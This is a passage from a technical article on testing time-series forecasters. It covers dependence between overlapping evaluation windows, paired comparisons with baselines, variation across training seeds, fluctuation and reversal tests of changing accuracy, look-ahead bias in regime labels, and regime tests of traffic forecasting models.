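$L_t$ is the loss on day $t$ and $\bar L$ is the mean loss. The weights fall steadily with the lag and are zero beyond lag $K$, which keeps the estimate from turning negative. A larger $K$ captures more of the dependence but makes the estimate noisier. One common rule sets $K$ to $4(n/100)^{2/9}$, rounded down, which gives 6 lags for 1,000 days. In the example, the standard error would then be about 0.044 instead of 0.051. With 20 lags it would be 0.048.

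The same rule gives only 4 lags for the 191 window averages, but overlap alone correlates windows up to 9 steps apart. The resulting standard error would be about a third too small even if the daily losses were independent. Computing the standard error from the stored daily losses avoids this problem.

A harder problem arises when the aim is to find regimes. A bad spell makes losses on neighbouring days resemble each other, which raises the estimated long-run variance and therefore the spread that the tester expects under stable conditions. In the example with a bad spell of 100 days, an estimate with 20 lags would raise the expected spread from 0.22 to nearly 0.29, so the observed 0.35 would no longer stand out. The tester can instead estimate the long-run variance from a quiet part of the record, but then somebody has to decide which part was quiet.

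### Resampling blocks

The block bootstrap needs no variance formula and works for any summary, including the worst window. The tester cuts the daily losses into blocks of, say, 20 consecutive days, draws blocks at random with replacement until they fill 1,000 days, and recalculates all 191 windows and their summaries. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much each summary varies. Days within a block keep their order, so resampling preserves short-term dependence but breaks up dependence that lasts longer than a block. If the worst tenth is much worse in the real record than in the resampled ones, the bad days probably came in spells longer than 20 days.

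The result of block resampling depends on the block length, so it makes sense to try several. Lee tested whether an extra input improved forecasts of crash months for eight US investment strategies from 2015 to 2024. Lee resampled the data in blocks of 12 months, then 6, 24 and 36, and kept results for the same month together because the strategies can crash at the same time. With 12-month blocks, the extra input worsened the average loss by 0.0024, with a range of about 0.0004 to 0.0046. Lee applies this range only to the observed record and does not claim it covers future years, because the series drift.

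Neither method does much for a test with few windows. Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, compared two models of 93 quarterly economic series in ten test years, from 2015 to 2024. One model won in all ten. The yearly differences had a correlation of 0.11 from one year to the next, which reduces the ten windows to an effective number of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}=10\times\frac{0.89}{1.11}\approx 8.$$

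The probability of winning every time by luck rises from 0.001 to 0.004, so the result still holds. Newey-West estimates and block resampling also support it, but Roshka treats them only as a check because ten observations are too few to estimate dependence reliably.

### An audit of overlapping windows

*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how overlap affects significance tests. It studies classifiers that read a few seconds of motion-sensor data and label what the wearer is doing, such as sitting or climbing stairs. Their windows share readings as forecast windows share days, but the size of the effect may differ for forecasting.

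In the simulations, both classifiers were right 80% of the time, so any significant difference between them was a false positive. A sound test at the 5% level should give a false positive in about 5% of the trials.

| Overlap of windows | False positives, windows treated as independent | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 16.9% | 7.2% |

The correction was a Newey-West estimate, calculated within each recording with at least twice as many lags as the overlap requires. It removed most of the excess at 75% overlap. When Shi and colleagues repeated the simulation with new random numbers, the corrected rate was 7.9%.

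Shi and colleagues then compared two real classifiers on two public datasets, one from the phones of 51 people and one from sensors worn on the thigh by 22 people. Raising the overlap from zero to 75% produced nearly four times as many test windows. This reduced the variance of the estimated difference between the classifiers by factors of 1.94 and 1.87 for two window lengths on the phone data, and by a factor of 1.75 on the thigh data. Correct confidence intervals were 1.22 to 1.66 times as wide as those that ignored the dependence between windows.

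In the 1,000-day example, this factor would be no more than 1, because the overlapping windows only average the same daily losses again. In the audit, each extra window required a new prediction from the classifier, which adds some information. A forecasting test resembles the audit when the tester adds forecast origins. It resembles the 1,000-day example when the tester only adds windows over stored losses.

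The audit's worst result came when the simulated subjects differed from each other and the claim was about new subjects. Treating windows as independent then gave 72.4% false positives, and correcting for dependence within each recording only lowered the rate to 66.2%. Giving each person a single result and comparing people lowered it to 5.5%. Having many windows from the same few people was little help in predicting how the classifiers would do on someone else.

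The same problem arises when a forecaster is tested on three towns to support a claim about towns in general, or through a single lockdown to support a claim about lockdowns. Using more windows doesn't make up for having observed only one lockdown.

The choice of score also affected how the classifiers compared. On the thigh data at 75% overlap, their accuracy differed by 0.07 percentage points, but a score that weighted each activity equally favoured one of them by 13 points. Sitting made up 52% of the windows and stairs less than 2%, so poor results on stairs hardly affected accuracy. A forecaster's average score over all windows gives little weight to rare conditions in the same way.

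### Many windows or many series

Some benchmark designers use dense windows to get stable results. *QuitoBench* (2026) moves its windows by a single step and scores hundreds or over a thousand per series. It contrasts this with GIFT-Eval, which uses at most 20 non-overlapping windows and, for long horizons, sometimes only one or two per series. With so few windows, the score depends heavily on where they start.

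The hourly test period in *QuitoBench* lasts about 1,536 hours, or 64 days. At the longest horizon, 512 hours, it yields 1,025 windows per series, although only three such horizons fit into the period without overlapping. Dense windows give a precise measure of the error in those 64 days, but the score may look stable because every window comes from the same two months. A model that fails in winter could still pass on every window of a summer test. The benchmark's 1,290 series add more variety than the extra windows do.

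In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter model that Google released on 31 August 2026, on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. Each series had up to three forecast origins 12 months apart, for a total of 2,932 forecasts. The horizon was 18 months, so consecutive forecasts shared six months of outcomes. To deal with this overlap, they averaged the errors within each series before any significance test and counted each series once.

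| Method | Mean scaled error | Series on which TimesFM-3 was better |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of three classical methods | 0.907 | 48.5% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.914 | |
| AutoARIMA | 0.923 | 52.6% |
| AutoETS | 0.951 | 54.1% |
| Theta | 0.970 | 56.8% |
| Repeating the last year | 1.280 | 80.1% |

The tests found no significant difference between TimesFM-3 and either the combination or AutoARIMA, which automatically fits a classical model of autocorrelation. TimesFM-3 significantly beat the other three methods. Counting 2,932 forecasts as separate tests would have made the small differences look more certain than they are.

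The method still assumes that the 1,000 series are independent, which is doubtful if many of them pass through the same recession. It also can't show how a model performs across regimes, because averaging the three origins hides whether the model did well at two of them and badly at the third. The researchers had planned to test the sequence of errors within each series, but three origins were too few to give the test any power.

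### Separating failure from difficulty

A model's window results can vary for several reasons at once. For model $m$, trained with random seed $r$ and scored on window $w$, the average loss can be written as

$$L_{m,r,w}=a_m+h_w+g_{m,w}+u_{m,r,w}+e_{m,r,w}.$$

The model's usual loss is $a_m$. The term $h_w$ is how hard the window is for every model, and $g_{m,w}$ is how much worse this kind of model does there than expected from its usual loss and the window's difficulty. The seed's effect is $u_{m,r,w}$, and $e_{m,r,w}$ is the remaining noise. Regime-dependent failure would show up in $g_{m,w}$, but the spread of a single model's results mixes that term with window difficulty, seed effects and noise.

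Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that researchers should examine errors window by window instead of publishing only averages. They warn that a high error may come from anomalies or abrupt shifts in the data and needn't mean the model is inadequate. The warning is fair, but it could also be used to excuse a bad model. If another forecaster with the same inputs did well in the same window, the data could be forecast.

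Comparing the model with a baseline on the same windows makes this check routine. In the made-up results below, the model has the same error during a storm and during an office closure.

| Window | Model | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 1.00 | 1.30 | −0.30 |
| Storm | 1.50 | 1.85 | −0.35 |
| Offices closed | 1.50 | 1.30 | +0.20 |

The storm raised the loss of both the model and the baseline, and the model kept its lead, while the closure raised only the model's loss. Subtracting the baseline's loss from the model's removes the shared term $h_w$ and leaves mainly the difference in how the two forecasters respond to the window.

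Pairing also removes much of the noise, since a surprise in the data usually increases both forecasters' errors. In Roshka's study, the squared errors of two of the models had a correlation of about 0.865. If the model and baseline in the 1,000-day example had that correlation, with the same standard deviation of 0.8 and the same autocorrelation, the spread of their paired differences across stable windows would be about 0.12 instead of 0.22.

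This is enough to reveal the 25-day bad spell that could not be detected from the spread of the model's own results. A window containing the whole spell has an average loss 0.5 higher than usual. That increase is about 2.3 standard deviations of the model's own results, no more than the worst of 191 stable windows would show by chance. If the baseline's loss stays at its usual level during the spell, the increase is over four standard deviations of the paired differences.

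How informative the comparison is depends on the baseline. In one simulation, Ebrahim and colleagues gave each method two years of monthly data with a yearly pattern and divided its error by that of the best method. The simple method of repeating last year's values was best, with a scaled error of 1.09. AutoARIMA's error was 2.30, so its ratio was 2.1. The researchers then ran the classical methods without specifying the yearly period, and the simple method's error rose to 4.26. AutoARIMA's error was still 2.30, but its ratio fell to about 1.6 because the best method was now TimesFM-3, at 1.45.

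A tester can guard against this by publishing the raw losses next to the differences and using two baselines that react differently. Repeating yesterday's value adapts quickly to a closure but handles weekends badly, whereas repeating the value from the same day last week does the opposite. If the model does worse than both in the same windows, the baselines are unlikely to be the reason.

### Repeated training

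A neural forecaster's trained parameters depend partly on the random seed, which determines its initial parameters and the order of the training data. A model may do badly in April because of its design and training data, or because one training run turned out poorly.

Coakley and Gundersen trained four kinds of forecaster 100 times for each dataset and horizon they tested, changing only the seed. On ETTh1, the hourly version of ETTm1, the seed's effect depended strongly on the model. After ten passes through the training data, the absolute error of Autoformer, a large model, had a mean of 0.511 and a range of 0.269 across seeds. The linear model NLinear had a mean of 0.392 and a range of 0.0008. Stopping after one pass cut Autoformer's mean error to 0.459 and its range to 0.088.

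Across all the forecasting experiments, an average of 2.8 runs in 100 were unusually bad outliers, compared with 1.0 in 100 for image classifiers. But each run had only one average error, so the experiments don't show whether these runs failed in every window or only in certain ones.

Other studies found that seeds have little effect. In *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), which covers 918 experiments, seeds accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in error. *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting nerve cell activity, reports a standard deviation of at most 0.0003 across seeds. The standard error across its 39 recording sessions was about 0.015, roughly fifty times as large.

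These results don't necessarily contradict the larger study, because both used at most three seeds per model. Three seeds are enough to show that typical runs agree, but if about 3% of training runs turn out badly, three runs will include no bad ones 92% of the time.

A model's results may also agree across seeds on ordinary data but differ under unusual conditions. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) retrained five kinds of forecaster with three seeds on four datasets and simulated faulty sensors. On clean data, a model's mean squared error differed by at most 0.052 between seeds. Under the worst fault, one model's score on the benchmark's measure of performance loss differed by 2.113 between seeds on Beijing air-quality data. The best model in each comparison stayed the same, but the exact rankings changed.

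To find failures specific to a type of model, a tester should train it with several seeds and score every run on the same windows. If all ten runs forecast April badly, for example, the fault lies in the design or the training data, whereas if only one does, that run was unlucky. Because the organisation will deploy only one run, the tester also has to score that run separately.

Users of a pretrained forecaster can't vary the training seed, because they all receive the same parameters. When Ebrahim and colleagues reran TimesFM-3 on some of their series, it reproduced its earlier forecasts exactly. A different pretraining run at Google might have produced a model with different weaknesses, but outsiders can't check this.

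### What a report should contain

Shi and colleagues list the minimum that a report on overlapping windows should state, including the claim it supports, the windows' length and stride, the number of independent units and the method used to estimate uncertainty. A report on a forecaster also needs the spread expected under stable conditions, a comparison with a baseline and the results for different seeds. The table illustrates such a report for the 1,000-day example with a bad spell on days 611 to 635. Its figures are invented but consistent with the calculations above.

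| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | How this model performed on this one series over these 1,000 days |
| Loss | Absolute error, scaled so that a typical day is 1 |
| Model | Frozen parameters; ten seeds, with the deployed run scored separately |
| Windows | 50 days, stride 5, assigned by target date; 191 windows, or 20 without overlap |
| Mean loss | 1.03, standard error 0.05 (Newey-West, 20 lags) |
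| Spread of window results | Standard deviation 0.24; 90th percentile 1.33; worst tenth 1.48 |
| Worst window | 1.66, days 601 to 650 |
| Spread expected without regimes | 0.22, usually between 0.16 and 0.28; estimated from days 1 to 500 |
| Difference from baseline | −0.27 on average; baseline better in 9 of 191 windows, all overlapping days 611 to 635 |
| Largest loss to baseline | 0.31, days 601 to 650 |
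| Seeds | Standard deviation of mean loss 0.01; the same 9 windows lost in all ten runs |

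## Testing whether accuracy changes over time

A forecaster whose forecasts are too low for ten years and too high for the next ten can have an average error of zero. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) reports something close to this in two sets of forecasts of US inflation two quarters ahead, one from Federal Reserve staff and the other from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. Both were too low in the 1970s, when oil prices kept pushing inflation up, and too high for long stretches afterwards.

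A standard test for this kind of bias regresses the forecast error on the forecast:

$$y_{t+h}-\hat{y}_{t+h}=\alpha+\beta\,\hat{y}_{t+h}+u_{t+h}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, the errors average zero and do not depend on the forecast, so a simple correction could not have improved the forecasts. Economists call such forecasts rational. Over the whole sample, Rossi found no evidence against rationality, with p-values of 0.81 for the Federal Reserve and 0.80 for the survey. She then used the fluctuation rationality test, which she and Tatevik Sekhposyan had published in 2016. It repeats the same test in a moving window, takes the largest test statistic and compares it with a critical value that allows for the search over windows. Both sets of forecasts failed at the 5% level.

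### Comparing two forecasters

The same cancelling happens when a tester compares two forecasters. Write $d_t=L^A_t-L^B_t$ for the loss differential, the loss of A minus the loss of B on the same target. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the statistic

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\Omega/n}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of the $n$ differentials and $\hat\Omega$ is their estimated long-run variance. If the two forecasters are equally accurate on average and the record is long, values beyond ±1.96 occur about 5% of the time. In a short record the estimate of $\Omega$ is itself unreliable. *ForeComp* (2026), a software package, collects versions of the test that allow for this.

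If A is better in the first half of the record and worse by the same amount in the second, $\bar d$ is zero and the statistic reveals nothing. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the fluctuation test for such cases. It has four steps:

1. Choose a window of $m$ differentials, which is a fraction $\mu=m/n$ of the record.
2. Move the window through the record one step at a time and average the differentials at each position.
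3. Divide each average by its standard error, $\sqrt{\hat\Omega/m}$. The result is a Diebold-Mariano statistic for that window alone.
4. Take the largest absolute value over all positions and compare it with a critical value for the chosen $\mu$.

The critical value has to exceed 1.96 because the test uses the most extreme result from many windows. At the 5% level, it is about 2.8 when the window covers half the record and about 3.4 when the window covers a tenth, since shorter windows give more opportunities for an extreme result to occur by chance.

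Rossi applied the fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate from two models. One predicts no change, which economists call a random walk. The other uses the difference between British and American interest rates. Over the full record, which starts in 1973, the random walk had a slightly lower error, 0.0245 against 0.0249. (Rossi labels these as mean squared errors, but they are probably root mean squared errors, since 2.5% is a plausible monthly error for this exchange rate.) Tests on the whole record found no significant difference. In the fluctuation test, the interest-rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not after that.

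The random walk is a special case of the interest-rate model. For such pairs, Rossi adjusts the squared errors to offset the noise from estimating the larger model's extra parameters. A significant result therefore shows that interest rates contained useful information in the mid-1980s, but a trader who had to estimate the model at the time would have gained less than the adjusted errors suggest.

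### The length of the window

In the 1,000-day example, the paired differences between two forecasters had a long-run variance of about 0.69. The table shows two made-up patterns of relative accuracy and the largest score each would produce if noise neither raised nor lowered it.

| Pattern | Whole record (critical value 1.96) | 500-day window (2.8) | 100-day window (3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better by 0.12 for 500 days, then worse by 0.12 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
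| A worse by 0.35 for 100 days in the middle, otherwise equal | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The long window detects the small, lasting difference because it averages away more noise, but it misses the 100-day failure, which makes up only a fifth of its data. The short window detects the failure and misses the small difference. A tester who tries both lengths and reports the one that worked has searched more widely than the critical value allows for, so testers should choose the length beforehand, based on how long the failures that matter last.

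A change in relative accuracy also inflates the estimated long-run variance, as a bad spell does for a single model's losses. In the first pattern, the switch from −0.12 to +0.12 would add about 0.3 to a Newey-West estimate with 20 lags, raising it from 0.69 to about 1. The score for the 500-day window would then fall from 3.2 to about 2.7, just below the critical value, so the test would miss the switch. The same inflation affects the whole-record test. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that when the mean differential varies over time, the Diebold-Mariano test's false-alarm rate shrinks towards zero in long records, and the test can lose power to detect real differences in average accuracy.

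Very short windows have been hard to use because the usual critical values become unreliable. Krueger's function for the fluctuation test accepts only windows between 10% and 90% of the record. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) develops a version for windows that cover a small and shrinking share of the record as the record grows. When there are many short windows, the largest score behaves roughly like the largest of many independent normal values. Extreme value theory gives a formula for the distribution of that maximum, so the tester doesn't need a simulated table of critical values.

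In one simulation, forecaster A was better early in the record, the two were then equal for a while, and B was better at the end. In the easier of two versions of this simulation, with 400 forecasts, the new test detected a difference about a third of the time. The Diebold-Mariano test did so about 3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The older fluctuation test with a short window did so about 47% of the time. But when the forecasters were equally good throughout, the older test falsely detected a difference in 13 to 17% of simulations with 400 forecasts, compared with 7 to 10% for the new test and a target of 5%.

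False alarms became much more common when only the volatility of the data changed. Demetrescu and colleagues simulated forecasters that stayed equally accurate while the size of the random shocks rose or fell permanently. The unadjusted fluctuation test with a short window wrongly detected a difference in accuracy in 26 to 75% of cases. When shocks are larger, window averages vary more, and a standard error calculated from the whole record is too small for them. Dividing each differential by an estimate of the standard deviation around its own date reduced the false alarm rate for the new test to about 2 to 5% with 400 forecasts, but it was still 9 to 13% with only 50. Electricity demand is often more volatile in winter than in spring, so a tester of load forecasts should probably make this adjustment routinely.

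Demetrescu and colleagues also compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with simple statistical methods for output, inflation, unemployment and housing starts. The professionals were more accurate mainly in recessions, and the two were about equally accurate in quieter times. For housing starts, most of the professionals' advantage came from the recessions around the oil crises and from the COVID-19 pandemic. Differences were mostly not significant in tests on the whole record. In some comparisons, the pandemic advantage was not significant even in the local tests, because one very large error increases the estimated variance along with the measured advantage.

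### One lasting switch

Sometimes accuracy changes once and stays changed, for example after a new tariff alters when people use electricity. Giacomini and Rossi designed the one-time reversal test for large, abrupt changes of this kind. For each candidate date $t$, the tester fits

$$d_j=\alpha+\delta\,D_j(t)+u_j,$$

where $D_j(t)$ is 1 up to date $t$ and 0 afterwards. The average differential is thus $\alpha+\delta$ before the switch and $\alpha$ after it. The tester calculates a statistic for the hypothesis that both are zero, repeats this for every date in the middle 70% of the record, and compares the largest value with a critical value that allows for the search. The date with the largest value is the estimated date of the switch.

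In the table's first pattern, where A's advantage reverses after 500 days, this statistic would be about 21, against a critical value of about 10. It combines the evidence from both halves, whereas the 500-day window uses only one half at a time. For the 100-day failure in the middle of the record, the statistic would be only about 3, since no single date separates good performance from bad. Because the test is limited to the middle 70% of the record, it cannot place a switch in the last 150 days of a 1,000-day record, which are the days an operator would most like to know about.

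The null hypothesis of both the fluctuation test and the reversal test is that the forecasters are equally accurate at every moment, so neither is strictly a test of change, despite its name. If A beats B by the same margin every day for three years, both tests will eventually reject the null, even though relative accuracy never changed. This matters when B is a weak baseline, because almost any competent model would then appear unstable.

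A test for change itself needs the null hypothesis that the average differential is constant, even if it is not zero, so that a constant lead does not count as change. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard tests for structural breaks to the differentials. The sup-Wald test compares the average before and after each possible break date and takes the largest discrepancy, while the UDmax test allows for several breaks. These tests are most useful when the model is not refitted, since refitting gradually adapts it to new conditions and shrinks the change the tests are meant to detect.

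### Breaks that leave accuracy unchanged

It might seem simpler to test whether the process behind the data has changed. Rossi shows with a few small models that this can mislead in both directions. Suppose that a day's demand differs from normal by $\beta$ times the previous day's temperature deviation, plus noise. Forecaster N ignores temperature and always predicts normal demand. Its expected squared error is

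$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\beta^2\sigma_X^2,$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of temperature. Forecaster T uses temperature, but with a coefficient frozen at 2, so its expected squared error is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2+(\beta-2)^2\sigma_X^2$. Let the noise variance be 4 throughout.

| Conditions | $\beta$ | $\sigma_X$ | Loss of N | Loss of T |
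|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Demand responds half as much, temperature varies twice as much | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Demand responds as before, temperature varies twice as much | 2 | 2 | 20 | 4 |

A break in the parameter is neither sufficient nor necessary for a change in accuracy. In the second row $\beta$ has halved but N is exactly as accurate as before, and in the third row N's loss has more than doubled although $\beta$ has not changed. Forecaster T depends on $\beta$ directly, and its loss does rise in the second row. But that loss could stay at 4 through the break if temperature varied as it did at the start and the noise variance fell from 4 to 3.

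Rossi concludes that anyone interested in forecasting performance should test the forecasts rather than the parameters. She also cites Diebold's reservation that a researcher who already knows which feature of a model to examine may have a more powerful test that uses all the data the model was fitted to. This is rarely possible with a neural forecaster, because no single parameter plays the role of $\beta$.

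### Scoring by regime

Moving windows work only if the days on which one forecaster does worse are close together. Suppose forecasters A and B are equally accurate except on public holidays, when A's loss is higher by 0.5, and that 30 of the 1,000 days are holidays. A 100-day window contains about three holidays, which raise its average differential by only 0.015, too little for any window test to detect. If the tester instead averages the differential over the 30 holidays alone, the standard error is about $0.416/\sqrt{30}=0.076$, since isolated days are nearly independent, and the difference is more than six standard errors from zero.

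This approach needs a label for every day. Calendar labels such as holidays and weekends are safe because they are known years ahead, but the other common kinds need more care.

A threshold label assigns a day to a regime when some quantity passes a set value, such as a temperature of 30°C. If the tester defines hot days as the hottest tenth of a ten-year record, the label for a day in the first year depends on temperatures in the following nine. If the label instead picks out days when demand itself was unusually high, it will include a disproportionate number of days when demand was higher than expected, so even the best possible forecast will be too low on average for those days. The tester can avoid this bias by labelling days by the forecast of demand, or by something else known at the forecast origin.

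A change-point algorithm divides the record at dates where its level or variability seems to shift. It may place a change at day 600, but only by using later data, because on the day itself one odd value would have looked like noise.

In a hidden Markov model, the process switches between a few unobserved states, and the model estimates the probability of each state on each day. Suppose there are two states, calm and turbulent. Daily price moves have a standard deviation of 1 in the calm state and 3 in the turbulent one, and each state has a 95% chance of continuing to the next day. The model updates the probability of state $k$ with each new observation $x_t$:

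$$w_{t|t}(k)=\frac{p_k(x_t)\,w_{t|t-1}(k)}{\sum_m p_m(x_t)\,w_{t|t-1}(m)}.$$

Here $w_{t|t-1}(k)$ is the probability of state $k$ before seeing $x_t$, and $p_k(x_t)$ is how likely $x_t$ is in that state. Suppose the probability of turbulence is 5% on day 0, and the price then moves by 2 on day 1 and 5 on day 2.

| Data used | Probability that day 1 was turbulent |
|---|---|
| Up to day 0 | 9.5% |
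| Up to day 1 (filtered) | 17% |
| Up to day 2 (smoothed) | 80% |

A move of 2 is about twice as likely in the turbulent state as in the calm one, so on the evening of day 1 the probability of turbulence has risen only to 17%. A move of 5 is practically impossible in the calm state, so the move on day 2 shows that day 2 was turbulent. Because states usually last, day 1 probably was too. Standard software often returns the smoothed probabilities, which are calculated from the whole record, and plotting them gives clearly separated blocks of calm and turbulence.

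A tester can use smoothed labels to describe the past, for example to say that the forecaster did badly in periods that turned out to be turbulent. But the labels can't support a rule such as "use the backup model in turbulent periods", because on the first day of such a period the operator would still have believed the market was calm.

Using filtered probabilities isn't always enough to prevent this. As Lee (2026), in *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting*, points out, a filter that moves only forward still uses the future if the tester estimated its parameters or scaled its inputs on the whole evaluation period. In the example, the standard deviation of 3 for the turbulent state might itself come from a crash that hadn't happened yet. Lee's procedure fits the model on data before each evaluation block and uses $w_{t|t-1}$, the probability available before the outcome, to weight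 the differentials:

$$\bar d_k=\frac{\sum_t w_{t|t-1}(k)\,d_t}{\sum_t w_{t|t-1}(k)}.$$

The study re-examined a preprint's claim that the relation between two series of stock returns varied with regimes estimated from data for 1990 to 2024. One series was the return on cheap stocks minus that on expensive ones, and the other was the return on small companies minus that on large ones. Lee tested whether the first series helped to forecast the second when every estimate used only earlier data. For 2010 to 2024, it made the forecasts slightly worse, both with and without regimes.

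Lee then extended the test to 30 pairs of series in each of four regional markets. None of the 2,400 comparisons, some weighted by regime, showed a clear effect in either direction. But correcting for false alarms across all 2,400 left the method little power. In simulations, it detected a strong effect 68% of the time when observations were independent and never when conditions were persistent or changed abruptly. The study is therefore good evidence that the original relation was of no use for forecasting in that period, but weak evidence that regimes never matter in such data.

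### Labels chosen after the errors

A tester can also create a false regime by looking at the errors before choosing its dates. In the stable version of the 1,000-day example, which has an autocorrelation of 0.6 and no regimes, the worst of the 191 windows typically has an average loss of about 1.5. Suppose a tester notices that this window coincided with a rail strike and tests whether the model does worse during strikes. The window's average loss is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The test is invalid because the tester chose the dates for their high losses and could have found some event to match any 50-day window.

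The problem is harder to notice when the labels look objective. A tester might compare losses on hot days, windy days, school holidays and days of high prices. With 20 such labels, each tested at the 5% level and roughly independent of the others, the chance of at least one false regime is 64%. Adjustable thresholds make this worse, because a tester can lower the cutoff for a hot day from 30°C to 28°C if that makes the difference significant.

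The simplest protection is to write down the labels before running the model. If the tester thought of a label after seeing the errors, they can treat it as a hypothesis and test it on later data or other series. With a long record, the tester can also search for labels in the first half and test the best one in the second. Block resampling is another check, if the tester repeats the entire search in every resampled record and not only the final comparison.

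### Whether a past lead predicts the next one

All of these tests check whether relative accuracy differed at some time in the past, but an operator choosing a model for next month needs to know whether a recent lead usually continues. A plot of the fluctuation test can mislead on this question because its windows are usually centred. With a 500-day window, the value plotted for 1 January includes about 250 days of later results.

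In 2006 Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed tests of whether information available at the origin predicts the loss differential. A simple version is the regression

$$d_{t+h}=a+b\,\bar d_t+v_{t+h},$$

where $\bar d_t$ is the average of the last $m$ differentials known at time $t$. If $b$ is zero, the recent ranking contains no information about the next result beyond the long-run average $a$. If $b$ is positive, recent leads tend to continue, and switching to the recent winner may pay. A record can show a highly significant change in the fluctuation test and still give no support for a positive $b$, for instance if it contains a single long-past episode like the pound-dollar one.

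Rossi found that several economic variables predicted US stock returns better than a random walk, but only in isolated periods, especially the 1950s for some variables. In her yearly data, none showed any advantage over the historical average return, a stronger benchmark. The economist Allan Timmermann has argued that successful forecasting methods in finance stop working once other investors adopt them, and a 1999 study of trading rules found that some lost their value soon after publication. This effect depends on people trading on the forecasts, so it shouldn't apply to a model of, say, household electricity demand.

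Rossi cites work by Jonathan Wright and Serena Ng showing that the variables that would have helped to predict the recession of 2007 to 2009 were not the ones that work in normal times. Someone who knows that a recession is coming may therefore be able to predict the ranking of forecasters fairly well. Recent performance doesn't show that a recession is coming, because just before it starts, the variables that work in normal times are still performing best.

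Demetrescu and colleagues note that their test can also run live, raising an alarm as soon as a window average crosses the limit. The alarm still comes late. In the 100-day failure from the table, A's loss was 0.35 higher than B's. If an operator watches the average of the last 100 days, it has to reach about 3.4 × 0.083 = 0.28 to trigger an alarm. Ignoring noise, that happens on day 81 of the failure. The failure ends 19 days later, but the alarm stays on for about another 19 days because the window still mostly covers the failure. An operator who used B whenever the alarm was on would have used A for most of the failure and B for almost three weeks after A had recovered. Switching to B at the alarm would have been worthwhile if A's decline had been permanent.

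## What tests by regime have found in forecasters used for decisions

An operator can identify some regimes from the calendar, without waiting for an alarm. Road traffic is convenient for studying them because weekends and rush hours recur every week. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) tested two frozen foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on traffic data from three parts of California. Each model received the last 512 readings from a sensor and forecast the next 12. The Los Angeles and San Francisco Bay Area datasets record speeds every five minutes, and the San Diego dataset counts vehicles every 15 minutes.

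In each dataset they compared a model's error on weekdays and weekends, in and out of rush hour, and at most of the sensors and a separate group in one area. They also measured how much the conditions in each pair differed, using the Wasserstein-1 distance. When both sets have the same number of readings, this is the average gap between readings after sorting each set and pairing them by rank. If weekday speeds are 40, 60 and 80 and weekend speeds are 30, 50 and 70, the distance is 10. Monitoring teams use such distances to judge how severe a shift is and which one to investigate first.

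| Dataset | Change of conditions | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | Other sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | Other sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
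| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The distances are in different units for speeds and vehicle counts, so they can be compared only within a dataset. In seven of the nine comparisons, neither model's error rose. Off-peak hours had the largest distance in every dataset, yet errors fell. In the San Diego dataset, weekends had the smallest of the three distances, yet Chronos-2's error rose by 29%.

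Light traffic may be easier to forecast, so Bishi and colleagues repeated the comparison relative to a historical average. The Los Angeles sensors no longer counted as a failure, because the historical average lost even more accuracy there. San Diego weekends still counted as one. The historical average had an error of 21.57 vehicles on those weekends and 27.93 over the whole test, so the weekends were easier to forecast. But Chronos-2's error was higher on weekends (26.14) than overall (21.70).

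The count of seven also depends on how error is measured and how the sensors are grouped. In San Diego's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third, but its error relative to the small number of vehicles rose by 63%. Grouping the sensors differently reduces the count to six. TimesFM's weekend increase might be chance, since resampling whole days gives a range from −2% to 20%, compared with 13% to 45% for Chronos-2.

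Almost all of the weekend failure happened on Saturdays, when Chronos-2's error was 67% above its weekday level, compared with 2% on Sundays. The length of the context may explain this. In San Diego, 512 readings cover 128 hours, so a forecast issued at noon on Saturday uses data going back to 4 a.m. on Monday, with none from an earlier weekend. By Sunday noon, the context includes a Saturday. An eight-day context would test this explanation, and Chronos-2 could accept about 85 days of such data. Bishi and colleagues list only variants with shorter contexts, of 48 or 24 hours, and neither brought the error down to that of the historical average.

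### Why a change of level does no harm

Chronos-2 standardises each context window $x$ using the window's own mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$. It then passes the result through a network $g$ and reverses the scaling:

$$f(x)=s(x)\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m(x)}{s(x)}\right)+m(x).$$

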